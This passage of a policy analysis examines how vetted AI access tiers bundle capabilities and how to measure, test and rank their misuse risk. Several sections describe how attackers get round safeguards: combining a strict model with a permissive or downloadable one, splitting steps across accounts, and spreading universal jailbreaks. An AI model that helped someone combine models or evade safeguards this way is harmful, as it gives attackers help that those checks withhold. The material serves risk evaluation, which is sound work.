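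But it only helps with projects that need both fields. Chan and colleagues worry most about combinations within biology, or between biology and things that no cyber classifier would catch, such as access to DNA synthesis and long autonomous work. The programme would still combine unlocked biology with long autonomous work. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, with protein-design tools and no human help, matched or beat skilled people at designing proteins and produced strong drug candidates for 9 of 14 targets.

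Chan and colleagues' recommendations for biological agents address the problem more directly. They recommend giving an agent only the permissions it needs, keeping its tools in a closed environment, requiring a person to approve safety-critical actions, and logging everything. They also want evaluators to test the whole agent with its tools, not only the model. These measures limit the combination of capabilities while leaving the knowledge available to the researcher, but they slow the unattended work that makes such agents valuable.

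### Combinations across companies

Unlocking one field at a time works only if the user can't get access to the other field elsewhere. Someone who belonged to both Anthropic's biology programme and OpenAI's Daybreak Red would have both fields unlocked, and neither company would see the whole project. In the three-step example, another company's model could supply the restricted step and raise the chance of success from 8% back to 73%.

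Requiring two approvals makes it harder for malicious applicants to get both capabilities. If each programme wrongly admitted 5% of them and the two programmes' mistakes were unrelated, only 0.25% would get into both. But the mistakes are probably related, because forged papers that fool one reviewer may well fool another. If they always did, 5% would get into both.

The other model may not require approval. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so for the kinds of attack it can carry out, Anthropic's cyber safeguards mostly lead a malicious biologist to use Kimi instead.

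Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people could misuse models in combination even when each seemed safe by itself. The models they tested are now obsolete. More recent evaluations don't repeat the experiment, but they suggest that its conditions still hold, since some models refuse nearly everything and others almost nothing.

Models that refuse few requests have become more capable. As they improve, an attacker has less need to combine them with a stricter model, because the permissive model can do the whole job. The strict model's safeguards then protect only the abilities that no other model offers. GPT-6 Astra's success on AISI's hardest network suggests that such abilities still exist in cybersecurity.

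Companies that make DNA to order face a similar difficulty, because a customer can divide a hazardous order among several suppliers. Chan and colleagues suggest that suppliers share records so that someone can see related orders together, and point to SecureDNA, a system that checks orders against a list of hazards without revealing either. AI companies would find this harder to copy, because conversations are harder to match against a list than DNA sequences. They could more easily share lists of banned accounts and of people with vetted access in more than one field. That would help against a person who applies under one name, but not against someone who combines a vetted account with a downloaded model.

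## Assessing one capability that comes only in a bundle

OpenAI says Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised attack work, comes with ten tools: web search, file search, image generation, a code interpreter, a hosted shell, a tool for applying patches to files, skills (packaged instructions for particular jobs), computer use, MCP (a standard way to connect a model to outside services) and tool search. Customers can't fine-tune the model.

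The hosted shell, which lets the model run commands on a computer that OpenAI provides, looks like one of the riskier items. OpenAI warns developers that running arbitrary commands can be dangerous, and tells them to isolate the machine, restrict the commands where possible and keep logs. How much misuse risk does the shell add by itself?

The shell's risk can't be assessed by comparing Red customers who have it with those who don't, because they all have it. Comparing Red with other tiers doesn't help either, since OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* lists the same ten tools for the tier below, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists them for the general-purpose model. No Red customer has fine-tuning, so experience with Red can't be used to estimate how much risk it would add.

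"Without the shell" is also ambiguous. Removing only OpenAI's hosted shell might reduce the risk very little, because customers can run a shell on their own computers, and the code interpreter and computer use offer other ways to run programs. Preventing the model from running any programs could reduce the risk a lot.

### Why usage data cannot separate the parts

Suppose that harm depends on two capabilities, a model's skill at writing exploits and a shell to run them in. Let x be 1 for users who have the skill and 0 for those who don't, and let y be the same for the shell. Then

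harm = a + b·x + c·y + d·x·y

Here a is the harm that users would do with neither capability, b is what the skill adds alone, c is what the shell adds alone, and d is the interaction. If every user has both capabilities or neither, x always equals y. The product x·y then equals x as well, because 1 × 1 = 1 and 0 × 0 = 0, and the formula shrinks to

harm = a + (b + c + d)·x

Data from these users can show the sum b + c + d, but not how much each term contributes. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Suppose the sum is 80. The data fit perfectly if b is 80 and the others are zero, which would make the shell harmless. They fit just as well if c is 80 and the others are zero, which would mean the shell accounts for the whole sum, or if b and c are each 8 and d is 64.

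Neither more users nor more incidents would help, because no user would have one capability without the other. Ten times as many users would only make the estimate of the sum about three times as precise. An investigator might learn from the logs that an intruder used the shell at every step, but not whether the intruder would have succeeded without it by copying the commands into their own computer.

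A few exceptions make it possible to estimate the split in principle, though not necessarily in practice. As an invented example, suppose a company withheld the shell from 30 randomly chosen members of a 3,000-member programme, and one member in 1,000 causes a serious incident each year. The company would expect 0.03 incidents a year in the group without the shell, so it could wait decades to learn anything.

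Developers choose tools for each request, so OpenAI's records should contain plenty of sessions without the shell. But people turn it on for work that needs it. If sessions with the shell led to more harm, the shell might be making attackers more dangerous, or attackers might simply be more likely to turn it on. Only random assignment, or something close to it, can separate the two explanations.

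### Three ways to divide a joint effect

Suppose someone has measured all four combinations and found the numbers in the two-step example. The attacker succeeds 1% of the time with neither capability, 9% with either one alone and 81% with both. The bundle adds 80 percentage points, but even with all four success rates known, there are three reasonable answers to how much of that gain comes from the shell.

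| Method | Credit to the skill | Credit to the shell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each part alone to nothing | 8 points | 8 points | 16 points |
| Remove each part from the full bundle | 72 points | 72 points | 144 points |
| Shapley value | 40 points | 40 points | 80 points |

Adding the shell alone raises success from 1% to 9%, while removing it from the full bundle lowers success from 81% to 9%. A part's Shapley value is the average increase it causes across every order in which the parts could be added. The shell adds 8 percentage points if it is added before the skill and 72 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is 40 points.

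The three methods differ only in how they treat the interaction, d. Adding each part alone leaves out d, so the shell is credited with c. Removing each part counts d in full for both parts, so the shell is credited with c + d. The Shapley value splits d equally between the parts, so the shell is credited with c + d/2.

The right figure depends on the decision. The 8-point figure applies to a company considering whether to give a shell to a model with little hacking skill, and the 72-point figure to one considering whether to take the shell away from a model that is already good at writing exploits. The Shapley value is useful for dividing a fixed total, such as a safety budget, or liability between a model's developer and a separate company that supplies the tools. It's a poor guide to adding or removing anything, because no change to this bundle would change the risk by 40 points.

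The methods diverge further as a bundle grows. Take the earlier three-step project, in which each kind of help raises the chance of success at one step from 10% to 90%. The first kind of help adds 0.8 percentage points to the project's chance of success, the second adds 7.2, and the third adds 64.8. The Shapley value of each kind is the average of these, about 24.3 points. A company that tested each kind alone and added up the results would expect the whole bundle to add 2.4 points, when it would actually add 72.8.

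Substitutes cause the opposite mistake. If both parts help with the same step, success is 9% with either one or with both. Removing only one changes nothing, so a company that tested removals one at a time would conclude that neither part matters, although together they add 8 points. This could easily happen with Daybreak Red, where several tools can run programs.

Another weakness of the Shapley value is that it depends on how finely someone lists the parts. Suppose the code interpreter would serve the attacker in the two-step example as well as the shell. If the two tools count as one item, they get 40 of the 80 points. If they count as separate items, they get 14.7 each, or 29.3 together, and the skill gets the other 50.7. A company could therefore make its tools look safer by dividing them into more items, even though the attack would be the same.

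### Switching parts off in the laboratory

The most direct remedy is to test the missing combinations. OpenAI can give a model the same tasks with and without the shell, even if it sells only one version. This provides success rates for each version, which customer records can't. But because the test involves no real attackers, it measures what the model can achieve, not how much harm people would do with it.

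A factorial test covers every combination of parts. Two parts have four combinations, as in the APT-Agent experiment with two extra components. Eight parts have 2⁸, or 256, and Red's ten tools have 1,024.

Automated runs are fairly cheap, even in these numbers. Ten runs of each of 256 combinations would cost about $26,000 for 2,560 runs, at the roughly $10 that AISI paid for a long attempt. Each run also counts towards the estimate for every part, because each part is included in half the runs and left out of the other half. With 1,280 runs on each side, the estimate of the shell's average effect would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points if success rates were near 50%. The estimate of the interaction between any two parts would be accurate to within about 8 points.

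Testing every combination is impractical in trials with people. Yu and colleagues recruited 40 testers for a full day of work to compare only two conditions. Filling 256 conditions with ten people each would take 2,560 testers, more than anyone could plausibly recruit. Researchers who want to know how tools combine with human skill therefore have to pick two or three parts to test.

A fractional design tests only a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. For eight parts, 64 combinations are enough to estimate the effect of each part and the interaction of every pair, and 16 are enough to estimate only the parts' own effects. Both numbers are based on the assumption that interactions among three or more parts are negligible.

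Harmful projects with several necessary steps can violate that assumption badly. Suppose a company studies the three-step project with only four of the eight combinations, testing each part alone and then all three together. The success rate is 0.9% in each of the first three tests and 72.9% in the last. To estimate the effect of the shell, the company subtracts the average without it (0.9%) from the average with it (36.9%) and gets 36 points. Testing all eight combinations, a full factorial test, would have given an average effect of 20 points. The other 16 points come from the interaction between the remaining two parts, which this design can't distinguish from the shell's own effect, so saving money on tests has brought back a small version of the identification problem.

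Fractional designs are therefore least reliable for strong complements, the combinations that matter most for misuse. Analysing ratios can help. In this example, each part multiplies the chance of success by nine whatever else is present, and ratios from the same four tests give that figure exactly. Real results rarely fit this pattern so well, and the method fails if some combination never succeeds.

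For a large bundle, a sensible compromise might be to test everything together, then retest with each part removed in turn and with each group of parts that could replace one another removed together. Parts that affect the results could then go into a small factorial test.

### Comparing tiers that differ in one respect

Comparing two existing tiers can serve as an experiment if they differ in only one way. OpenAI lets approved customers switch between standard and reduced safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol by changing one setting in the request. The model and tools stay the same, so any difference in the results should come from the safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, are a similar pair.

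GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber are not such a pair, because OpenAI changed the Cyber model's skills as well as its willingness to help. GPT-5.6-Cyber also reasons at greater length. OpenAI lists a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of 1,050,000 tokens for Sol, the model behind Daybreak Blue, and 400,000 for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The smaller window could be a handicap on a large codebase.

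When GPT-5.6-Cyber beats Sol on ExploitGym, the gap reflects all of these differences. To separate willingness from skill, OpenAI would have to train two more versions, one that only refuses less and one that only has the extra skill, and give all four models the same context window and token budget.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a cleaner comparison. OpenAI tested Sol and its successor Astra, each with and without Daybreak Blue, which amounts to a two-factor factorial test. The last column is calculated from the other four.

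| Task | Sol, standard | Sol with Blue | Astra, standard | Astra with Blue | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% | +4.6 points |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% | +11.5 points |

Nearly all of the gain comes from Blue. Replacing Sol with Astra under the standard safeguards slightly lowers completion on both tasks. On red-teaming, Blue adds 58 points for Sol and 69.5 for Astra, so the newer model and the lighter safeguards are weak complements.

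Sol scored 90% on exploits with Blue, which also confirms that Blue users can get more offensive help than Sol's 2% completion rate on OpenAI's test of advanced requests suggests.

The comparison is limited because using Astra instead of Sol is itself a bundle of many changes. Also, OpenAI designed the tasks to check that safeguards don't obstruct defenders, so the scores probably reflect willingness to help more than skill.

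Part of the test covered a combination that most customers could not buy. According to OpenAI, in November Astra still had standard safeguards for Blue customers, and only Red customers could get it with reduced refusals. Testing such a combination helps measurement because it fills in a cell of the table that would otherwise stay empty, and a laboratory can do this before deciding whether to sell the combination.

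Developers can also isolate the effect of refusals by training a "helpful-only" version to comply with everything. On a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, OpenAI reports a score of 0.40 for ordinary Astra and 0.35 for a helpful-only model. On predicting how well coronaviruses enter cells, ordinary Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only model scored 0.45. If refusals were the only difference, the helpful-only model should have done at least as well on both. Its lower score on the protein test may be due to chance, or the different training may have changed more than the refusals.

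A company that has no such version can still estimate upper and lower limits for the effect of refusals on the score. On 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical obstacles to making biological weapons, Astra scored 63.3%. Counting every refusal or evasive answer as correct raised the score to 90%. The model's score if it answered everything presumably lies between the two. The range is wide, but reporting it avoids treating a refusal as evidence that the model doesn't know the answer.

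A test also has to leave room for improvement. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how much Astra gains from longer reasoning. OpenAI suspects that the model's memory of old flaws inflated the score.

Some 2026 evaluations tested a bundle only as a whole. To see whether Astra could attack well-protected software by itself, OpenAI gave it web access, research tools, a high reasoning setting and up to 64 subagents (additional agents that work on parts of the job). After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser, though the test copy lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. This is strong evidence of what the whole bundle can do, but it provides almost no evidence of how much the web access or the subagents contributed. The security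 firm Irregular tested Astra without internet access but on different tasks, so comparing its results with OpenAI's doesn't show how much web access helped either.

Developers have to decide which combinations to test separately. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses extra computing power in parallel. OpenAI generally treated the ordinary model's safety results as good proxies for Pro's, and tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially change the risk. This saves money, but the developer has to guess where the interactions are before measuring them.

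### What outsiders can and cannot test

An ordinary API customer could run Astra with and without the shell by leaving the tool out of some requests. But public safeguards would be on, so they would mostly learn how the shell affects tasks that those safeguards allow. Testing the riskier tasks requires access to a vetted tier. By November, OpenAI no longer let individuals apply for Daybreak Red, so an independent researcher would need the backing of an approved organisation.

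A researcher can also easily change two things at once by accident. The shell works only through OpenAI's Responses API, so a researcher might remove it by switching to the older Chat Completions interface. But OpenAI does not monitor Astra for misaligned actions there, so the switch would remove that monitoring too. The default safeguards also differ between models. On older models, a request that doesn't specify the safeguard setting gets the highest Daybreak tier the customer has, but starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, it gets standard safeguards. An approved customer who left the setting out when comparing an old model with a new one could mistake a change in safeguards for a change in the model.

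Testing can also change the behavior being measured. OpenAI may move an account with a pattern of risky requests to stricter blocking. Suppose a researcher sent hundreds of harmful requests with the shell on, then hundreds more with it off. The model might refuse more in the second batch because of the stricter blocking, and the researcher might wrongly attribute the difference to the shell. Randomly mixing shell-on and shell-off requests would reduce this problem, though the later half of the experiment would still face stricter limits.

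Unless the company agrees, outsiders can't train a variant that differs in one respect, obtain a helpful-only version, or see how thousands of other customers use the tools. Some evaluators get special access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received a helpful-only version of Astra as well as two with safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests with the cyber safeguards disabled, and AISI notes that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on. Outsiders without such access can't test the models with safeguards off, so the public depends on the company and a few chosen evaluators for half of the comparison between performance with and without safeguards.

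### Why companies sell bundles

Companies have ordinary reasons for bundling, since every extra version of a product needs testing and support, and some need their own safeguards. For example, OpenAI uses classifiers to monitor patterns inside a model for signs that it is about to produce something harmful, and it has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each model. Offering eight optional tools in every combination would mean checking 256 versions.

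Customers also want the capabilities together. A defender who finds a flaw has to confirm that it is real, write a patch and test it, which means reading code, running commands and editing files. Having to apply separately for each capability would slow the work considerably, and most defenders would apply for all of them.

Companies bundle tools for cost and convenience, and could separate them if they had to. Refusing requests that name the shell, for example, would take little engineering. Skills are much harder to separate because they come from one underlying model. The knowledge that lets a model find a flaw overlaps with the knowledge that lets it exploit the flaw, and a company can't separate the two by withholding some of the weights. Training the model to refuse or putting a classifier in front of it suppresses a skill without removing it.

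### When the risk of the whole bundle is enough

A regulator might reply that most of this is unnecessary, because if people can get the parts only together, only the risk of the whole matters. OpenAI reasoned roughly this way about Astra. To decide whether the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability, the company asked what it could do with the right tools and access, and did not need to know how much each tool contributed.

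The reply holds when the choice is all or nothing, for example when a government must permit or forbid a tier exactly as the company sells it. The evaluators should then test the tier with everything switched on, because testing the parts separately and adding up the results would miss the interactions between them.

Testing only the whole bundle fails when the regulator could order a change to one part. For example, two bundles might each raise an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 81%. In the first, the skill or the shell alone gives 9%, while in the second, either alone gives 81%. A test of the whole bundle can't distinguish them. But removing the shell would cut the attacker's chance to 9% in the first case, and in the second would leave it at 81% while inconveniencing defenders. A regulator who knows only the total may have to choose between banning everything and allowing everything.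 The June order that covered both Claude models shows how imprecise a remedy for a whole bundle can be.

The reply also fails when the bundle changes. The model behind Daybreak Red can be replaced within months, and a company can add a tool at any time, so a result for the old bundle goes out of date. Someone who knew how the parts interacted could at least judge which changes called for a new test.

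Finally, attackers don't have to use the bundle as sold. Someone who stole a model's weights would have the skill without the company's monitoring, and could supply their own shell. Someone with only a chat account could paste the model's commands into their own terminal. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes people who combine harmless-looking steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

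A regulator could cover most of these cases without 256 tests by requiring one test of the whole bundle and one for each change it might realistically order. For Daybreak Red, that might mean three tests: one with everything turned on, one without any tools that can run programs, and one without web access.

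## Turning measurements into a ranking

A simple way to combine measurements of a tier is to estimate how many extra attacks succeed each year because the tier exists:

extra successful attacks = holders × malicious share × chance of obtaining dangerous help × added chance of success

Holders are everyone with access, including people who stole, borrowed or bought it. The malicious share is the fraction of holders who attempt an attack during the year. The chance of obtaining dangerous help depends on how well the tier's limits work, and the added chance of success is how much that help raises an attacker's chance of success above the baseline. Multiplying the number of extra successful attacks by the average harm per attack gives the expected harm.

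### Two tiers with nearly equal totals

Suppose a company has a public tier with 100 million users, 1,000 of them malicious, and a vetted tier with about 9,400 holders, ten of them malicious. Five of the ten got past the check in the earlier screening example, and the other five use leaked accounts. The public tier's safeguards stop nearly every malicious user, and the vetted tier's stop very few. (All these numbers are invented.)

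| | Public tier | Vetted tier |
|---|---|---|
| Holders | 100 million | about 9,400 |
| Malicious holders | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of obtaining dangerous help | 1% | 90% |
| Added chance of success | 5 points | 5 points |
| Extra successful attacks per year | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Extra attacks per million holders | 0.005 | about 48 |

The totals nearly tie, but the risk per holder is nearly 10,000 times higher in the vetted tier.

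Small changes would reverse the order of the totals. If the company improved the public safeguards so that 0.8% of malicious users got help instead of 1%, the public total would fall to 0.4 and the vetted tier would rank higher. Two more leaked accounts would also reverse the order by raising the vetted total to 0.54. Safeguard tests are not nearly precise enough to distinguish totals this close. Even a trial with 1,000 realistic attackers would estimate a 1% rate with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points.

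A large failure matters more than these small changes. If a universal jailbreak spread and half of the malicious public users got help, the public tier would add 25 attacks a year, more than 50 times the vetted tier's total.

Measuring harm instead of counting attacks can also change the ranking. Suppose the malicious users in the vetted tier are mostly professionals who attack large companies and cause $20 million of damage each time, while the average attacker on the public tier causes $2 million. The expected harm is then $9 million a year from the vetted tier and $1 million from the public one.

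### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes only the effect of access on whether an attack succeeds. Access can also encourage more people to attack, let each attacker make more attempts, or increase the damage from attacks that would have succeeded anyway. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller version that allows for all of these. For each type of attack, it multiplies attempts, chance of success and harm, both with and without AI, and takes the difference.

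A single figure for the added chance of success also leaves out differences between attackers, and no simple rule corrects for this. AI raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios that Barrett, Murray and colleagues modelled in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, but it did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse.

An average doesn't show how attacks cluster. An average of half an attack a year could mean one attack every two years, or one jailbreak every twenty years that enables ten attacks. The second is much worse for anyone who has to plan for a bad year.

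Whether an attacker gets dangerous help also often depends on how long they work at it, so Clymer and colleagues built their model around time. Experts estimate how an attacker's chance of success grows with time on a project, both without the AI assistant and with an unrestricted version of it. A red team then measures how much time the safeguards add, and the model adds that time to the estimate for the unrestricted version. The last input is how long attackers are willing to keep going.

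For example, suppose a project takes 40 weeks without AI and 10 weeks with an unrestricted model, and getting around the safeguards takes another 15. The attacker now needs 25 weeks. Someone who would give up after 20 weeks still fails, and someone willing to spend 50 would have succeeded anyway. The tier makes the difference only for people whose patience runs out between 25 and 40 weeks, so a company could reduce the risk a lot by adding 15 more weeks of work, even though every jailbreak would still be possible. (These numbers are invented too.)

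Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the risk model's assumptions are false, though they think developers can choose conservative assumptions. The risk model covers only novices, treats the number of attempts per year as fixed, and assumes that the AI assistant affects risk only by saving time. That last assumption fits a slow biology project better than a computer break-in that the assistant carries out itself.

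They also used the model to simulate a sudden failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer who could respond within a month had enough time. This simulation is useful for comparing worst cases because the result depends on how quickly a company can cut off access. A month would be too slow for an attack that takes only a few days, and a company can't cut off access to weights that people have already downloaded.

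### A ranking of release conditions by expected harm

Anterola and colleagues applied their version of the formula to cybercrime. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and divided this among ten types of attack, from phishing to the compromise of a whole country's systems. They then estimated how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through an API. For other release conditions, they multiplied this added harm by an exposure figure, the share of the public API's harm that would remain.

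| Release condition | Exposure relative to public API | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted API for vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

The exposure figures vary with the attacker's skill. For the trusted API, they range from 0.001 for amateurs, who rarely pass identity checks, to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. As a result, moderately skilled attackers, such as gangs that hold large companies to ransom, cause about half of the remaining harm on the trusted API but only about a quarter of the harm on the public API.

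The order of this ranking is an assumption. Anterola and colleagues say that the exposure figures are their own estimates, not measurements. Those figures fall in the same order at every level of attacker skill, so open weights would rank worst and internal use best regardless of any assumptions about cybercrime. The paper's sensitivity test varies the $500 billion starting figure from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which changes all the totals by the same proportion and so can't change the order.

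The filtered public API causes more than 100 times as much harm as the trusted one here, whereas the public and vetted tiers nearly tied in the invented example. The results differ mainly because Anterola and colleagues assume filters remove only about 40% of the harm, while the example assumes safeguards stop 99% of malicious users. To match the trusted API, the filters would have to remove about 99.5% of the harm. The ranking by total risk therefore depends heavily on how well public safeguards hold, and tests by AISI and FAR.AI suggest that this differs greatly between experts and opportunists.

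Anterola and colleagues are confident in only one result, that a public API for such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. Trusted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below that amount. They present the 1.5% figure as a target for auditors to check and do not claim any existing programme meets it.

The paper gives no figure for biology, because attacks are so rare that there is almost no record to start from, and no validated test covers the whole path from an idea to a released pathogen. To put cyber and biology tiers on one list, the paper suggests relating both to California's AI law, SB-53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Treating the two thresholds as equivalent would value each death or serious injury at about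 $20 million. People can reasonably reject that figure, but it at least makes the trade-off explicit.

### Ranking rules that need fewer numbers

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* rates an AI system on four axes rather than estimating harm. The axes are capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field where people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. Each axis indicates one of three tiers, and the system goes into the highest one indicated. An agent with modest abilities moves towards the top tier if it can act for long periods on someone's behalf, and a developer can't lower a powerful model's tier by saying it is for education.

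This rule prevents a good score on one axis from hiding a bad score on another, which suits a worst-case view of risk. But it produces many ties. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, so capability alone would put both in the top tier, although their safeguards are very different. The tiering model also limits the top tier to vetted organisations, so applying it literally would close Fable 5.2 to the public. Because the rule doesn't account for how many people have access, it can't rank tiers by total risk.

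**Summed scores** are the most familiar alternative. Assessors give each tier points on several factors and add them up. But the factors of risk multiply, so if nobody with access to a tier is malicious, the tier has no misuse risk. Its sum would still include points for capability.

Adding points works if each point always stands for the same multiple, such as a factor of ten. The public tier in the example then gets 8 points for its 100 million holders, −5 for a malicious share of one in 100,000, −2 for the 1% chance of help and −1.3 for the added chance of success, for a total of −0.3. The vetted tier's total is −0.35. These totals correspond to 0.5 and 0.45 attacks, because adding exponents of ten is the same as multiplying the original numbers.

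Few scoring schemes work this way. Anthropic's jailbreak severity scale, for example, can give the same total to techniques with very different risks. Scorers also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. The blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009) cites an analysis in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. If people scored access tiers like that, most tiers would differ by only a point or two.

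A **risk matrix** is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. (RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix is a different kind of table.) Suppose "medium" likelihood means 10% to 50% a year and "medium" severity means $100 million to $1 billion. A tier with a 9% annual chance of a $900 million attack has low likelihood and an expected harm of $81 million a year. Another tier with an 11% chance of a $110 million attack has medium likelihood and an expected harm of about $12 million. Both attacks have medium severity, so the matrix would rank the second tier higher, although its expected harm is about a seventh of the first tier's.

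In an influential 2008 criticism of risk matrices, Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10% (Eight to Late, 2009). *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reproduces one of his examples, in which a matrix from a US military standard puts two fuel leaks in the wrong order. Matrices do worst when the likely hazards are mild and the unlikely ones severe, in which case a random ranking would be better (Eight to Late, 2009).

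Access tiers may well fit that pattern, since a public tier gives many amateurs a little help and a vetted tier could give a few professionals a lot. Narrower bands would reduce the errors, but an assessor who knows the numbers well enough to use narrow bands could multiply those numbers instead.

Experts can also **compare tiers in pairs**, picking the riskier of the two each time, and a statistical model turns their choices into a ranking. This is easier than estimating probabilities and manageable for a short list, since 12 tiers make only 66 pairs. But the experts must agree on what "riskier" means. Suppose one expert ranks three tiers A, B, C by risk per user, a second ranks them B, C, A by total risk, and a third ranks them C, A, B by the worst case. Two of the three think A is riskier than B, two think B is riskier than C, and two think C is riskier than A. These majority choices form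 a cycle and don't produce a ranking, even though no expert has made a mistake.

**Dominance** is the most cautious rule. It ranks one tier above another only if the first is at least as risky on every factor and riskier on at least one. It needs only the order of the tiers on each factor, not exact numbers, and the result holds for any formula in which more of a factor means more risk. It can't rank the invented public and vetted tiers, because the public tier has more malicious users but the vetted tier gives each malicious user more help.

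Even Anthropic's Red Team Access and Defense Access would probably stay unranked, because Red Team Access permits everything Defense Access does and more, but its members pass stricter checks. Dominance is more useful for judging a change to one tier. If OpenAI let Daybreak Red customers fine-tune the model and changed nothing else, the new tier would be at least as risky as the old one on every factor. The same would be true if a company published a model's weights and kept hosting it.

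The rules differ most in how they treat missing information.

| Rule | Result for the two invented tiers | When a measurement is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for expected attacks | Public slightly riskier in total | Needs an estimate, ideally a range |
| Highest tier on any axis | Tie, if both use the same frontier model | Missing safety evidence can move a system up a tier |
| Summed scores | Depends on the scale | A blank usually counts as zero, so the tier looks safer |
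| Risk matrix | Depends on where the bands begin and end | An assessor picks a cell, and the guess looks like a measurement |
| Expert pairwise comparison | Depends on the meaning of "riskier" | Each expert fills the gap privately |
| Dominance | Unranked | The pair stays unranked |

MAIAM's approach gives developers a reason to supply the evidence, but it also means that a model can be placed in a high tier more because evidence is missing than because the model is dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored companies' safety policies on 65 weighted criteria and gave no credit for commitments that a company had not written down. Those scores measure safety, so a gap counts against the company. If scores for risk were summed in the same way, a zero for missing information would count in the company's favour unless the scorer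 prevented it.

It is probably best to rank access tiers by dominance where that determines their order and by the formula everywhere else, using ranges instead of single numbers.

### How to report uncertainty in a ranking

A ranking that gives only the order "public, then vetted" does not show how close the comparison is. Reporting how often one tier outranks the other across the plausible assumptions is more informative.

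Suppose three of the numbers for the two invented tiers are uncertain. The public tier has 300, 1,000 or 3,000 malicious users, of whom 0.1%, 1% or 10% obtain help. The vetted tier has 3, 10 or 30 malicious users, and 90% of them obtain help as before. The public tier has the higher total in 16 of the 27 possible combinations, or 59%.

| Malicious public users who obtain help | Combinations in which the public tier has the higher total |
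|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 of 9 |
| 1% | 6 of 9 |
| 10% | 9 of 9 |

The two tiers have nearly equal chances of ranking higher by total risk, so the next thing to measure is the share of malicious users who get past the public safeguards. If better tests established that only 0.1% do, the vetted tier would almost certainly rank higher, and at 10% the public tier always would. The ranking per holder is solid because the vetted tier has the higher risk in all 27 combinations, by a factor of at least 90.

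The uncertain numbers don't include the added chance of success because it is the same for both tiers and cancels out. A number can be very uncertain and still not affect the ranking. For example, Anterola and colleagues have two estimates of how often one kind of attack on a company succeeds, 60% and 8.4%, and using the lower one would leave their five release conditions in the same order.

The 59% is a probability only if all 27 combinations are equally likely, and they rarely are. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more careful procedure.

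Experts give each number as a range, with some values more likely than others. A computer then draws a random value for every number, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times. When comparing two tiers, the computer should use the same draw for anything they share, such as the strength of the underlying model. Otherwise the tiers will seem harder to tell apart than they are.

The share also depends on the ranges of assumptions someone considers plausible. If the company that sells the tiers picks the ranges, it can change the 59% substantially without changing any data, so it should publish the ranges with the result.

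### Why a riskier tier may be worth keeping

A ranking by misuse risk isn't enough to decide which tiers should exist, because it leaves out the attacks that each tier prevents. In the invented example, nearly all of the 9,400 people in the vetted tier are defenders. If one in 1,000 of them prevented a successful attack each year, the tier would prevent about nine attacks and cause 0.45. Closing it because of its high risk per holder would then leave the public worse off.

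Defensive benefits can also reach people who never use the tier. Clymer and colleagues describe better defences as reducing an attacker's chance of success or the damage from each attack. A patch for a widely used program protects its users even from attackers who use other companies' models or no AI at all. In biology, Chan and colleagues support giving qualified defenders privileged access to frontier models, alongside better surveillance for new pathogens.

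These benefits are harder to measure than the harms, because a prevented attack usually leaves no record. Anterola and colleagues left defence out of their main estimate, then checked how much it might matter. Most of the $67.9 billion came from high-volume crime such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most mature. Preventing 75% of that harm would reduce the total to $30.7 billion, and preventing all of it would leave $18.25 billion. The conclusion that a public API would add more than $1 billion of harm therefore still holds. But they give no data for their judgement about defensive AI, and they don't consider which tier would supply the defence. If vetted defenders supplied most of it, the benefit would favour the vetted tier, not the public one.

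Comparing average benefits with average harms may not be enough where the worst case is a pandemic. MAIAM adds a ceiling on capability, above which nobody should build or use a system under any form of access. A regulator could combine the two ideas by ruling out tiers whose worst case is intolerable, then comparing the benefits and harms of the rest.

### Who assigns the rank

MAIAM describes three arrangements for assigning access tiers. Developers can assign tiers themselves, which is fast but lacks independent verification. Regulators can set legal thresholds, which have authority but are coarse and slow to change. It recommends the third arrangement, in which an independent body certifies each assignment against published evidence.

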